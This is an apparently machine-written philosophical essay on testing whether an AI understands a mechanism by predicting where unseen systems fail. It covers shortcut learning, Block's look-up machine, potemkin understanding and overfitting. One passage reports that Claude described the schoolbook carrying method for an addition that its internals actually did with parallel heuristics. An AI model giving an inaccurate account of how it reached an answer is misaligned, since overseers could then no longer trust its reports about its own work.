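# Predicting Failures in Unseen Systems as a Test of Whether an AI Understands a Mechanism

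## Grasping a mechanism and matching instances

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can correctly answer questions about how something behaves either because it has learned how the thing works or because the questions resemble others it has seen. Both lead to the same answers on familiar questions, so those answers alone do not show which the AI relied on. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several ways to find out, including testing whether the AI can predict where systems it has never seen will fail.

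Chen, Grimm and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Machine understanding* (2026) with two imagined programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP returns the measured distance from a table covering a finite list of times. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. On the same assessment, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores air resistance, which slows real objects slightly and so already affects the distances in LOOK-UP's table.

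In an invented example, a ball falls through air that limits its speed to 50 metres per second in a long fall, and LOOK-UP's table lists the distance fallen after each whole second. In 2 seconds the ball drops 19.1 metres. LOOK-UP returns that figure, while EQUATION gives 19.6, which a strict marker would count as wrong. In 2.5 seconds the ball drops 29.5 metres. EQUATION gives 30.6, about a metre too far. LOOK-UP has no entry for that time, and if it uses a neighbouring one it returns 19.1 or 41.8, both more than ten metres off.

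A new question can be so similar to old ones that a program can answer it by resemblance alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that a new time separates the programs, which is true if the table is a bare one. But a table that averaged its entries for 2 and 3 seconds would give 30.4, slightly better than the formula, and would still contain nothing about gravity.

### Mechanisms and accounts of them

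A mechanism consists of the parts of a system, and the dependencies among them, that produce its behaviour. Philosophers have offered many rival definitions. This one is close to the minimal definition that the philosopher Stuart Glennan and others settled on, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes that definition as broadly adopted and uses the greenhouse effect as its example. Sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the Earth, the Earth gives off infrared radiation, and gases such as carbon dioxide absorb it, so heat gets in more easily than it gets out.

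A correct link between an input and an output falls short of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes that a randomised trial can establish that a drug brings about recovery without revealing how the drug works. A merely predictive link provides even less. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) gives the example of a barometer, whose reading helps to forecast the weather but does not produce it. Even EQUATION is incomplete by this standard, because it describes how distance depends on time under a steady pull but omits the air, which is part of the real mechanism. Someone who knows about the omission can also predict which objects the formula will be badly wrong for. For example, its errors will be much larger for feathers than for steel balls.

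An account is whatever a person or an AI holds about how a mechanism works. People can state an account in words or formulas, but it can also be implicit in what someone does. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), car mechanics who understand engines can make sense of models they have never encountered and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. Some of these mechanics could show what they know only through their work, not in writing.

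Instance matching means answering a new case by its resemblance to known cases, without using the dependencies that produce the behaviour. LOOK-UP works only this way, and the averaging table is a smoother version of it. The philosopher Ned Block used look-up tables to argue that a machine could even imitate intelligent conversation by this method. Instance matching is often a good way to get answers, but it offers no guidance after a change in the dependencies or in the conditions under which they operate.

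### Woodward's criterion

The philosopher James Woodward (1997) proposed a criterion that bears directly on this weakness. He argued that a good explanation both shows that an outcome was predictable from the starting conditions and answers "what if things had been different" questions about how the outcome would have changed had those conditions changed.

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, gave the idea a more exact form. An explanation cites the values of some variables X₁, …, Xₙ and a rule Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ) that yields the outcome Y. The rule explains Y only if it stays correct under at least some interventions that would alter Y. An intervention here is a change to the X variables that affects Y through those variables and by no other path, as in a well-controlled experiment. Their example is the height of a plant:

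Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Here X₁ is the amount of water, X₂ is the amount of fertiliser, and U is unknown sources of error. If extra water ΔX₁ adds about a₁ΔX₁ to the plant's height, the rule explains something, but not much, because it breaks down easily. For example, it fails if the plant gets a whole season's water on the last day. A theory of plant physiology would hold under more such changes, so Hitchcock and Woodward consider it the deeper explanation.

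Falling bodies show the same gradation. LOOK-UP's table was made on Earth and is no help on other planets. Galileo's law in the form h = 4.9t² gives the height of a fall from its duration, but it treats the Earth's gravity as a fixed number, so it fails on Mars and for drops from heights that are large compared with the Earth's radius. EQUATION does better if its user may reset g. With the Martian value of about 3.7, it gives 11.6 metres for a fall of 2.5 seconds. Newton's laws can be used to calculate g from a planet's mass and radius, so they also cover planets where nobody has measured a fall.

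Possessing a formula is not enough, however. Hitchcock and Woodward construct a doctored version of Galileo's law:

h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ) = at²

At each of the listed heights h₀ to hₙ, one of the brackets is zero, so the added product is zero and the equation agrees with the true law. Between those heights, the equation is wrong. It is in effect a look-up table in the form of an equation, and they deny that it explains anything, because even the smallest change to the actual height takes it outside the cases where it holds. To explain, a rule must hold under all changes in some neighbourhood of the actual case.

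The criterion also excludes facts that accompany an outcome without affecting it. A man who takes birth-control pills does not become pregnant, but he would not have become pregnant without them.

Grasping a mechanism does not guarantee a higher score. Hitchcock and Woodward observe that in biology and the social sciences, shallow rules fitted closely to the data are often more accurate than deeper theories on the kinds of cases they were fitted to. LOOK-UP, with its score of 83%, is in the same position. Comparing scores on familiar cases therefore cannot show which program has the better account, and may favour the wrong one.

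### Internal model or ability

Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on every figure but disagree about which program understands falling objects better, because they have different ideas of what understanding is. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP for its score, while Dr Decode chooses EQUATION because its inner structure captures something about the process that generated the data.

Dr Decode holds a model-based view, on which understanding consists of having internal properties, such as representations or algorithms, that correspond to the thing understood. Bieger and Thórisson defend a view of this kind in *Evaluating Understanding*. They hold that an agent understands a phenomenon perfectly if its models accurately and completely capture the relations within the phenomenon and the phenomenon's relations to other things. It is hard to say which internal properties count and to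 detect them reliably. A system might also have the right properties but not use them. Few people would say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if they kept misapplying it, even if a scan found the law encoded in their brain.

An ability-based view defines understanding by what a system can do. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) make this view precise in *Understanding Understanding*. They fix a set of questions, a probability for each question, and a way of scoring answers from 0 to 1. A system understands the subject if its average score reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and its chance of giving a ridiculous answer (one that scores 0) stays below a very small limit, such as 0.001. They add that probing a system's internal state yields nothing useful beyond its observed competence.

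A defender of the ability-based view can prefer EQUATION too, provided that the ability includes handling new cases. Both programs pass the assessment that Chen and colleagues describe, which has a pass mark of 0.7. But if the questions cover every possible time up to ten seconds, LOOK-UP's bare table fails because it contains almost none of those times. The harder problem for this view is to say which ability a finite number of right answers has revealed. EQUATION's right answers might show a grasp of falling objects in general, or only of medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum.

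How to interpret a test score depends on whether performing well constitutes understanding or is only evidence of it, as a fever is evidence of an infection. In practice the two views differ less than they seem to. Leyton-Brown and Shoham concede that only a test of every question would bring certainty, and that for any interesting subject an examiner has to sample. A test score is therefore evidence on both views, of a wider ability for Dr Benchmark and of an internal model for Dr Decode.

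The strength of the evidence depends on what else could have produced the score. Bar examinations work tolerably well for law students, because a student who passes usually has the knowledge and skills that the examination samples. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, scored among the top 10% on the bar examination, but Chen and colleagues doubt that its score supports the same inference. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out that an examination designed for people is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do. Otherwise the model can answer every question on the examination correctly and still fail on questions that no examiner thought to ask. Memorisation could also explain a high score. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) attributes current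 benchmark scores to a mixture of memorised test material, generalisation within the range of the training data, and reliance on surface patterns.

Prediction tests are open to similar doubts. Bieger and Thórisson treat success on them as some evidence of understanding. They treat failure as a sign that something went wrong, though it doesn't show what. For example, a system might have an accurate model of a circuit but fail because it can't reason backwards from the circuit's output to its inputs.

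Some philosophers also require that an account come about in the right way, or that understanding include a felt experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Jonathan Kvanvig in which a reader's dyslexia happens to turn every error in a bad history book into a truth. Kvanvig allows that the reader could understand the subject, while others deny that such luck can produce understanding. Requiring felt experience may be plausible for understanding grief but is less so for understanding falling objects. A prediction test cannot settle either issue. A system's history still matters, however, because a system that has already seen the answers can repeat them without understanding.

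### Training data, test data and shortcuts

Most current AI systems learn from examples. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, called the training data. Developers hold back other examples as test data, to see how the network does on examples it did not train on. Test data is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one, such as another hospital with different equipment and patients. Fine-tuning is further training of a network that has already been trained on another, usually larger, set of examples.

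A network that does well on in-distribution test data has done more than memorise, but it may still have learned a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data though not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines this precisely by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part adds information about the answer beyond what the core part provides in training but not in use. A network has learned a shortcut if it relies on the spurious part.

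Chest X-rays provide a much-studied example. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the image. A network trained to recognise collapsed lungs can therefore score well by looking for drains. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained networks on up to 24,000 images from one collection. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a network ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. With the largest training set, the AUC was 0.85 when all the collapsed lungs in the test had drains and 0.77 when none did. On images from a second collection, the figures were 0.81 and 0.66. A detector would be most useful for patients without drains, since many of them have not yet been treated.

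Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, produced an extreme case of this effect. They fine-tuned a network trained on everyday photographs on 2,307 chest X-rays, selected so that three quarters of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a drain and most of the other images did not. The AUC was 0.995 on test images that followed this pattern. It was 0.23, far worse than guessing, on images that reversed it, with drains only where the lung had not collapsed. They then rescaled the network's scores separately for images with and without drains, without changing the network itself, and the AUC was 0.73 on both kinds of image. The network had contained information about the disease, but the drain had outweighed it. This is a problem for Dr Decode, who could have looked inside, found the diagnostic features, and credited understanding to a network that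 was mainly detecting drains.

The drain also fails Woodward's criterion, because adding it to the image or removing it would not change whether the lung is collapsed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test data often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, so an ordinary test set will rarely expose a model's reliance on the drain. Exposing it requires cases in which the shortcut and the mechanism lead to different answers.

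The proposed test is to use an account formed on one set of systems to predict the conditions under which other systems will depart from what people specified or expected. The other systems must have had no part in forming the account, and the predictor must not have seen their behaviour. If these predictions come true more often than predictions drawn from the most similar known cases, that is evidence that the account describes the mechanism and does not merely match instances.

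## The argument from successful prediction to understanding

The inference from correct predictions to a grasp of the mechanism has three premises:

- Whoever grasps a mechanism can say where else it operates and where it breaks down.
- Whoever only matches instances will seldom get those cases right.
- The correct predictions came from the predictor's account of the mechanism.

If all three hold, correct predictions about unseen systems are evidence that the predictor grasps the mechanism.

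Pendulum clocks are a simple example. A full swing of a pendulum takes T = 2π√(L/g) seconds, where L is the pendulum's length in metres and g is the strength of gravity. Someone who worked this out from clocks in living rooms can predict how clocks will go wrong in other conditions. If the room warms by 10 degrees Celsius, a steel rod lengthens by about 0.012%, so each swing takes 0.006% longer and the clock loses about five seconds a day. On the Moon, where gravity is a sixth as strong, the clock would run at about two fifths of its proper speed. In an orbiting spacecraft it would not run at all, although a spring-driven wristwatch would. Someone who had only noticed that well-made clocks keep good time would expect all of these clocks to keep good time.

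The premises usually hold, but not always, so the argument provides evidence rather than proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely a correct prediction is from someone who understands the mechanism than from someone who does not. If many people who understand a mechanism still predict badly, a wrong prediction is only weak evidence that someone does not understand it. A correct prediction can still be good evidence of understanding, as long as instance matchers rarely make it.

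### Understanding without correct predictions

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *Why We Care About Understanding* that to understand a domain is to have a mental model of how its parts relate, and that such a model enables prediction. Their example is Johannes Kepler, who condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by abbreviating recurring words, but the shorthand would contain only the positions Brahe recorded. Kepler's third law relates any planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year, so it applies even to Uranus, which Brahe never observed. Uranus is about 19.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and the law correctly gives it a year of 19.2^1.5, or about 84, Earth years.

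Queloz and Beckmann suggest that people need the concept of understanding because they have to decide whom to trust in unfamiliar conditions and can seldom watch enough of someone's work to judge directly. This would explain why people take erratic failure in such conditions as a sign that someone does not understand.

However, even a person who knows exactly how a system works cannot always predict what it will do. Biologists use the rule xₙ₊₁ = r·xₙ(1 − xₙ) as a simple model of a population, where x is the population's size as a share of some maximum and r is a rate of growth. When r is 4, a small error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step. Sequences that start at 0.3 and 0.3000001 bear no resemblance to each other after about 25 steps. Someone who measures the starting value to seven decimal places therefore cannot predict the population at step 50. Systems with this sensitivity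 to small errors, such as the weather, are called chaotic.

Someone who understands the rule can still tell which populations can be forecast far ahead, and roughly when forecasts of the others will fail. When r is 2.8, for example, errors shrink, and the population settles at 0.643 from any start between 0 and 1. A test would detect this knowledge if it included a question about where forecasting fails, but not if it covered only the value at step 50.

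A predictor may also lack facts about the target. A clockmaker who assumes a steel rod will expect the clock to lose five seconds a day in a warm room, and will be wrong if the rod is Invar, an alloy that barely expands. The mistake is about the rod's material, not how pendulums work. An examiner can avoid this by supplying the relevant facts, or by asking what would happen if the rod were steel.

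The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general form of this difficulty early in the twentieth century. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, a hypothesis yields a prediction only in combination with auxiliary assumptions about instruments, surroundings and much else. If the prediction turns out false, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but the experiment doesn't show which.

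Two episodes in astronomy illustrate the Duhem problem. When Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. There was no such planet, and Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually explained the discrepancy. Astronomers could not tell from the failed predictions alone that the first was due to an incomplete list of planets and the second to the theory itself.

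Similarly, an AI's wrong prediction about an unseen system may come from a faulty description of the system, a misread question or an arithmetic error. Examiners can check some of these separately, as astronomers did when they pointed telescopes at Neptune's predicted position. They can also test the same account on several systems that require different auxiliary assumptions. If predictions about pendulum clocks with steel, brass and wooden rods all fail, the most likely source of the error is the formula.

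A system may even have the right account and the right facts but fail to use them. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that this is common in large language models. On their view, a model contains many mechanisms that work in parallel, some more reliable than others, and its answer depends on which prevail. They cite an experiment in which models failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. When the experimenters amplified the reliable ones, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%.

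Another of their cases is a network that learned to predict the turns of taxis in Manhattan. It made impossible moves on unusual routes, and the researchers who built it concluded that it was far from having learned the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later extracted an accurate map from the network's internal activity and traced the errors to the part that tracks the taxi's position on that map.

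Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, meaning how accurate and general its internal machinery is, from its hold, meaning how reliably that machinery controls the output. A prediction test measures both together, so a wrong prediction is weak evidence that the model lacks an account of the mechanism, although it is good evidence that nobody should rely on the model in such cases. This doesn't weaken the evidence from a right prediction, whose strength depends on how often predictors without understanding get the same answer.

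### Correct predictions without understanding

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine that converses sensibly by look-up alone. Its programmers list every series of sentences that someone could type in an hour, and keep those that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When a person types sentence A, the machine picks at random a stored conversation that begins with A, and types its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C, and types its fourth sentence. It can continue this way for an hour, whatever the person types. Yet in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

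The machine could also pass a test on unseen systems. Its tape already holds a sensible reply for any system that an examiner could describe within the hour, including systems nobody has built. The programmers would have had to work out those replies, so a correct prediction would be evidence that they understood the mechanism, not that the machine did.

The obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. *Behaviorism and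 psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence. The claim that instance matchers seldom predict unseen systems correctly is about what is likely, so a machine that is merely possible does not refute it.

Nelson Goodman's 1955 "grue" puzzle concerns what a predictor has learned from its examples. A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two rules make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Hitchcock and Woodward's doctored version of Galileo's law is the same kind of rule, since it is right at every listed height and wrong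 in between.

Goodman's puzzle affects the test twice, because a predictor may learn a grue-like rule from the source systems, and that rule may still fail on an eleventh unseen system after ten correct predictions. Goodman's answer was that people are entitled to extend terms such as "green" to new cases because those terms have a long record of successful use in predictions. A machine's counterpart to that record is its inductive bias, the kinds of rule it tends to learn when many rules fit the data. A learner biased towards simple rules about colour would not learn a grue-like rule.

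A network's biases may differ from those of its examiners. A doctor would find "has a chest drain" a bizarre rule for diagnosing a collapsed lung, but the networks trained on chest X-rays readily adopted it. No finite test can exclude every such rule, but examiners can choose unseen systems for which plausible rival rules give different predictions, such as patients without drains.

A predictor might also rely on many small heuristics that together imitate a rule. Queloz and Beckmann describe how Claude, Anthropic's language model, adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network uses stored associations to estimate that the sum is near 92. Another uses only the final digits to determine that the sum ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the right answer. This works whenever the estimate is off by less than five, so it can also work for sums that are new to the model. When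 asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens.

Using heuristics like these can amount to more than instance matching. Queloz and Beckmann argue that a crude heuristic can be part of a sound procedure if other pathways make up for its imprecision. A heuristic can also track a real dependency, since the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers added. A collection of heuristics that kept giving right answers about every sort of unseen system would have to reflect the dependencies somehow. The worry is a collection that works across a wide range of cases but fails outside it. Researchers have found that Llama 3, a model from Meta, does arithmetic with heuristics that each operate only over a restricted range of numbers. A test with numbers from inside those ranges would not reveal the limits.

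Current training corpora are large enough to make some of these objections practical, but not all of them. A corpus of 100 trillion words can hold 5 trillion sentences of 20 words, which is half a percent of the 10¹⁵ that Block assumed make sense, so a table of whole conversations is still impossible. But Block also suggested a hybrid that combines a modest store of conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist and fooled people for short periods with 200 lines of code. Its main trick was to look for keywords. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father.

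A hybrid of this kind is much more realistic, because examiners ask about the kinds of system that people write about rather than drawing questions evenly from all possible sentences. Many textbooks explain why pendulum clocks run slow, so a language model could answer the questions about the Moon and the warm room by adapting a passage from its training data. It would then be echoing people who understood the mechanism, much as Block's machine echoes its programmers. More training text also supports more heuristics, which together work over a wider range of cases. The additional examples rule out many of the odd rules in Goodman's problem, but only within the range that the examples cover.

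Instance matching may therefore succeed for a well-documented mechanism. Examiners can measure how well it does by running a matching control, a baseline that predicts each new case from the most similar known ones. If the control does as well as the AI, the AI's correct predictions are not evidence that it understands the mechanism.

### Correct predictions from false theories

Correct predictions are also poor evidence for an account that did not produce them. Block describes a man named Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves and playing them against the other. His games are no evidence of how well he understands chess. The same is true of an AI's score on a test whose answers it has already seen. Some patterns of activity inside neural networks also predict an output without helping to cause it.

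Even an account that did produce the predictions may be false. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light to a competition held by the French Academy of Sciences. Siméon Poisson, a judge who favoured the rival particle theory, derived a consequence that seemed absurd. If Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. François Arago, another judge, did the experiment and found the spot.

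When light from a distant source falls squarely on a disc of radius R, the waves passing its edge reinforce one another at the point a distance z directly behind the disc's centre. They arrive there in step because every point on the edge is the same distance, √(R² + z²), from that point. Elsewhere in the shadow the distances differ, and the waves largely cancel.

Fresnel believed that these waves were vibrations in the ether, a medium filling all of space. Scientists have since abandoned the ether, which Votsis uses in *Taking up Space* as a test case for how they build and modify theories. Fresnel's theory led to a correct and surprising prediction about a case that had played no part in forming it, even though the ether does not exist.

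Larry Laudan used a list of such theories to argue against scientific realism, the view that the success of the best scientific theories shows that they are at least approximately true. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), he attacked the claims that the things successful theories describe exist and that later theories preserve what earlier ones got right. As the philosopher John Worrall summarises the dispute, realists ask how a theory could predict so much while being radically wrong about what lies behind the phenomena. Laudan answers with theories that were once successful but whose central objects, according to current science, do not exist. Besides the ether, his list includes phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to give off, and caloric, a fluid that chemists once identified with heat.

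Many realists reply that a successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory needed to derive it. Deriving the bright spot requires the distances and the way that waves add up, but no assumption about the medium that carries the waves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces this line of thought to Duhem and to the mathematician Henri Poincaré. Poincaré's main example was Fresnel's equations for how much light reflects where two materials meet. When light in a material of refractive index n₁ strikes one of index n₂ head-on, the reflected share is ((n₁ − n₂)/(n₁ + n₂))², which is 4% for air (1.0) and glass (1.5). Maxwell's electromagnetic theory yields the same equations, but with a quite different interpretation. Poincaré concluded that the equations had described real relations between things whose nature remained hidden.

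One objection to this reply is that it relies on hindsight. Once later science has discarded the rest of a theory, it is easy to identify the parts that produced its successful predictions, and Fresnel himself did not separate the waves from their medium in this way. But researchers can make the distinction in advance by removing an assumption and checking whether the prediction still follows. They can also look for cases in which the doubtful part should make a difference. The bright spot had not tested Fresnel's assumption of an ether, but measurements of the speed of light could, because the speed should vary with direction if the Earth moves through an ether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this variation in 1887 and did not find what the theory led them to expect.

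A correct prediction therefore supports the dependencies that the predictor used to derive it, but gives little support to the rest of the account. Newton's mechanics led astronomers to Neptune because it is very nearly right about how planets pull on one another, even though relativity later replaced it. Philosophers disagree about whether a partly false account can amount to understanding. Chen and colleagues report that some think it can, because scientists learn a great deal from deliberate falsehoods such as frictionless planes. Others reply that scientists learn only from the true parts of these idealisations. EQUATION, which leaves out the air, is a small example of the same problem.

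### Potemkin understanding

The simplest way to find out whether someone's answers come from a correct account is to ask for the account. This works fairly well with people, but Mancoridis and colleagues argue that it does not work with language models. They begin by explaining why it works with people.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each possible example as valid or invalid, and writes f* for the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions are therefore enough to expose the mistake. The paper calls a minimal set of such questions a keystone set. If an interpretation that a human might have agrees with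 f* on the keystone set, it agrees with f* everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation is one that no human would have, but is still right on the whole keystone set. The term refers to the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great.

To look for it, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, they then set it three kinds of task:

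- In classification, the model judged whether an example fitted the concept. The answers were wrong about 28% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
- In generation, the model produced an example that met given constraints, and failed 40% of the time.
- In editing, the model altered an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, and again failed 40% of the time.

The best-known example in "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" involves the ABAB rhyme scheme. GPT-4o correctly explained that the first line must rhyme with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft", but when asked whether these words rhyme, it correctly said that they do not.

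Giving a single definition might be too easy a test of understanding, so Mancoridis and colleagues also simulated a stricter standard, which required a model to define the concept and classify several examples correctly. Under this standard, the model's results on ten further questions were only modestly better.

They also checked whether the models held consistent but unusual interpretations or contradicted themselves. Each model produced an example or a counterexample of a concept and later judged, in a separate query, whether it fitted the concept. On average, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, but the rate was 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering. In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. The grades conflicted with the intended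 ones about 31% of the time, and o3-mini did no better than average. This test detects inconsistency but can't show whether it comes from the answer or the grading.

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that the study has no human baseline. Students often memorise definitions that they cannot apply, so the assumption that a correct definition guarantees understanding in people is doubtful too. The objection is fair, because the paper compares models with people only by giving examples of mistakes that, in its view, a person who understood the concept would not make. The post also objects that the paper doubles its error rates so that 1 represents chance, and it halves all of them to compensate. But the paper states that it scaled only the classification results, so the 40% rates for generation and editing should not be halved. Even with its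 lower figures, the post accepts the study as some evidence that language models generalise poorly.

Queloz and Beckmann accept the results but object to the name, because something does lie behind the façade. GPT-4o could both explain the rhyme scheme and recognise the failed rhyme. Its behaviour cannot show whether the machinery for writing the rhyme was missing, inactive, misapplied or overridden. People who can explain a thing can usually also do it and spot mistakes in it, but in a language model each of these abilities may depend on different machinery.

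Other studies have found similar gaps. The Science News article *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* reported in 2024 that GPT-4 and other models often failed questions about AI-generated text and images. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), language models played firms choosing positions in a market, a standard problem in economics. GPT-4.1-mini described the correct strategy roughly 30% of the time but carried it out in only 1 of 135 trials. The newer GPT-5-mini did better. In one of five conditions, it described and carried out the correct strategy equally often, though only 25.9% of the time. The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates do not describe current models.

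These results cast doubt on stated accounts as evidence of understanding, which strengthens the case for testing predictions. A model can produce a correct definition by recalling a passage it has seen many times, but a new example requires it to apply the definition. The results also make it less certain that correct predictions came from the stated account. If a model's explanation can differ from what it does when it fails, the two can also differ when it succeeds, as they did when Claude added 36 and 59. A correct prediction may therefore support an account that is implicit in the model's behaviour and differs from the one it states.

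An examiner could make sure that an AI's predictions come from its stated account of a mechanism by having it write the account as a program, then running that program on descriptions of unseen systems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar solution to the "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes down a suitable algorithm and then makes mistakes as it works through the steps. The gap disappears if an ordinary program, called an interpreter, executes the algorithm instead. Correct predictions from the program would support the account as written, because nothing else could have produced them, but they would not show that the AI relies on that account when it answers by itself.

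## Prediction before the fact and fitting after it

Someone can build or adjust an account to fit a fact, which philosophers call accommodation, or can finish the account first and then find that it fits. Many scientists and philosophers give the account more credit in the second case, though they disagree about why. This matters for AI because training a network to fit its examples is accommodation on a very large scale.

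### What makes a prediction novel

In the nineteenth century, critics complained that scientists could adjust theories about unobservable things, such as the ether, to agree with any data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes William Whewell's answer that some of these theories also predicted surprising phenomena nobody had yet observed. Whewell thought a theory could not do so by chance and must therefore be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and that scientists should not give them much weight.

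Karl Popper valued predictions for the risk they involve. He thought followers of Freud could explain any behaviour after the event, whereas observations could contradict Einstein's theory. In his view, a successful prediction did not make a theory probable, but scientists could tentatively accept a theory that had survived such tests. Imre Lakatos applied a similar standard to whole research programmes, in which scientists keep a core of claims and revise the assumptions around it. A programme makes progress if its revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true.

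Popper and Lakatos both relied on temporal novelty, which a fact has if nobody knew it when the theory was constructed. The value of the evidence then depends, oddly, on when the fact was discovered. Astronomers had known about an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit for more than 50 years when Einstein's general relativity gave the right figure for it in 1915. Elie Zahar argued in 1973 that the drift still counted as a novel prediction because Einstein had not used it to construct the theory, a property philosophers call use-novelty. Use-novelty can be hard to establish because it depends on what the theorist had in mind, and scholars still dispute how much Mercury influenced Einstein.

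Worrall asks whether anyone would need the fact to construct the theory, so his version does not depend on the theorist's biography. The wave theory of light, for example, does not fix the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp, so physicists have to measure it. If the light passes through two slits 0.5 millimetres apart and makes bright bands 1.18 millimetres apart on a screen a metre away, the wavelength is 0.5 × 1.18 / 1000 millimetres, or 590 nanometres. These bands support that figure only for someone who already has reason to accept the wave theory. With that wavelength, the theory also predicts that a single slit 0.1 millimetres wide will produce its first dark bands 5.9 millimetres from the centre of the same screen. If it does, the wave theory itself gains support, because nobody needed that measurement to work out the wavelength.

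### The risk of overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain that prediction has an advantage over accommodation (fitting a theory to data already known) because accommodation often leads to overfitting. Measurements contain errors, so a curve that passes exactly through every data point fits the errors as well as the pattern, which makes its predictions worse.

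In an invented example, a spring stretches 2 centimetres for each kilogram hung from it, and someone measures the stretch for five loads with typical errors of 0.3 centimetres. The straight line that best fits the readings is y = 0.17 + 1.97x, where x is the load in kilograms and y is the stretch in centimetres. A fourth-degree polynomial, which has five adjustable numbers, can pass through all five readings.

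| Load (kg) | True stretch (cm) | Reading | Straight line | Fourth-degree curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | none | 0.2 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| 6 | 12.0 | none | 12.0 | 21.3 |

The curve fits the readings perfectly, but it implies that the spring stretches by 9 centimetres with nothing hanging from it.

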